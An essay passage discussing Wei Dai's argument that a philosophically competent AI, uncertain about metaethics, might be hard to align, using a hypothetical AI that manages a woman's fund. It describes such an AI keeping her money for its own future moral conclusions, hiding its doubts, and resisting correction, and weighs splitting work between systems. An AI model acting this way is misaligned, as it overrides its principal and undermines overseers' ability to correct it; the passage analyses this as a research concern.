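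Someone else recommended relying on evolutionary moral psychology and avoiding philosophy entirely, but called this a form of naturalism, which is itself a metaethical theory. Dai associates overconfidence with accepting counterintuitive conclusions, but another commenter disagreed, having seen people defend their untested intuitions just as confidently. Ines's AI should therefore be as careful about locking in her horror at the vast population as it is about locking in the theory that overrides it.

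### An AI with its own doubts

Dai has since argued that an AI good enough at philosophy to handle these questions might be hard to align. Metaethics is unsolved, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. Some plausible positions imply that an AI ought to serve objective morality even when it conflicts with what people want. Others imply that the AI's real values are whatever it would endorse on reflection, which may differ from anyone else's. An AI that gave these positions some credence could not be certain that it should serve human values.

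Such an AI might gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until someone has solved moral philosophy, as Dai thinks a competent person in its position should. This would keep the AI's own options open. If it did this with Ines's fund, it would be keeping the money for whatever it eventually concluded, even if she concluded something else.

Dai expects training for alignment to work against this kind of reasoning and possibly distort it. The AI might adopt a strong anti-realism because that fits best with being certain that it should serve people. It might accept uncertainty in general but avoid applying it to its own values, or it might hide its doubts. He sees a similar conflict in training an AI to accept correction, since the people correcting it will sometimes be wrong about very important things. The argument has made him less hopeful about AIs that are both aligned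 and philosophically competent, though he is unsure how much weight to give it.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it is motivated to do, which Dai thinks is true of present designs. One respondent questioned whether a single system has to do everything. Some systems could do philosophical research without applying the results to themselves, others could plan on behalf of people, and others could only follow instructions. The respondent was unsure whether this would remove the conflict. Another expected an aligned AI to admit its moral uncertainty, and asked whether training pushes towards certainty.

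Dividing the work between two systems would suit Ines fairly well. One could assess arguments about population by her standard and report to her, while the other managed the fund and acted on the reports only with her approval. The first system's uncertainty about morality would then not directly affect how her money was managed. But the second system would still need a rule for what to do when the reports conflicted or arrived faster than she could read them.
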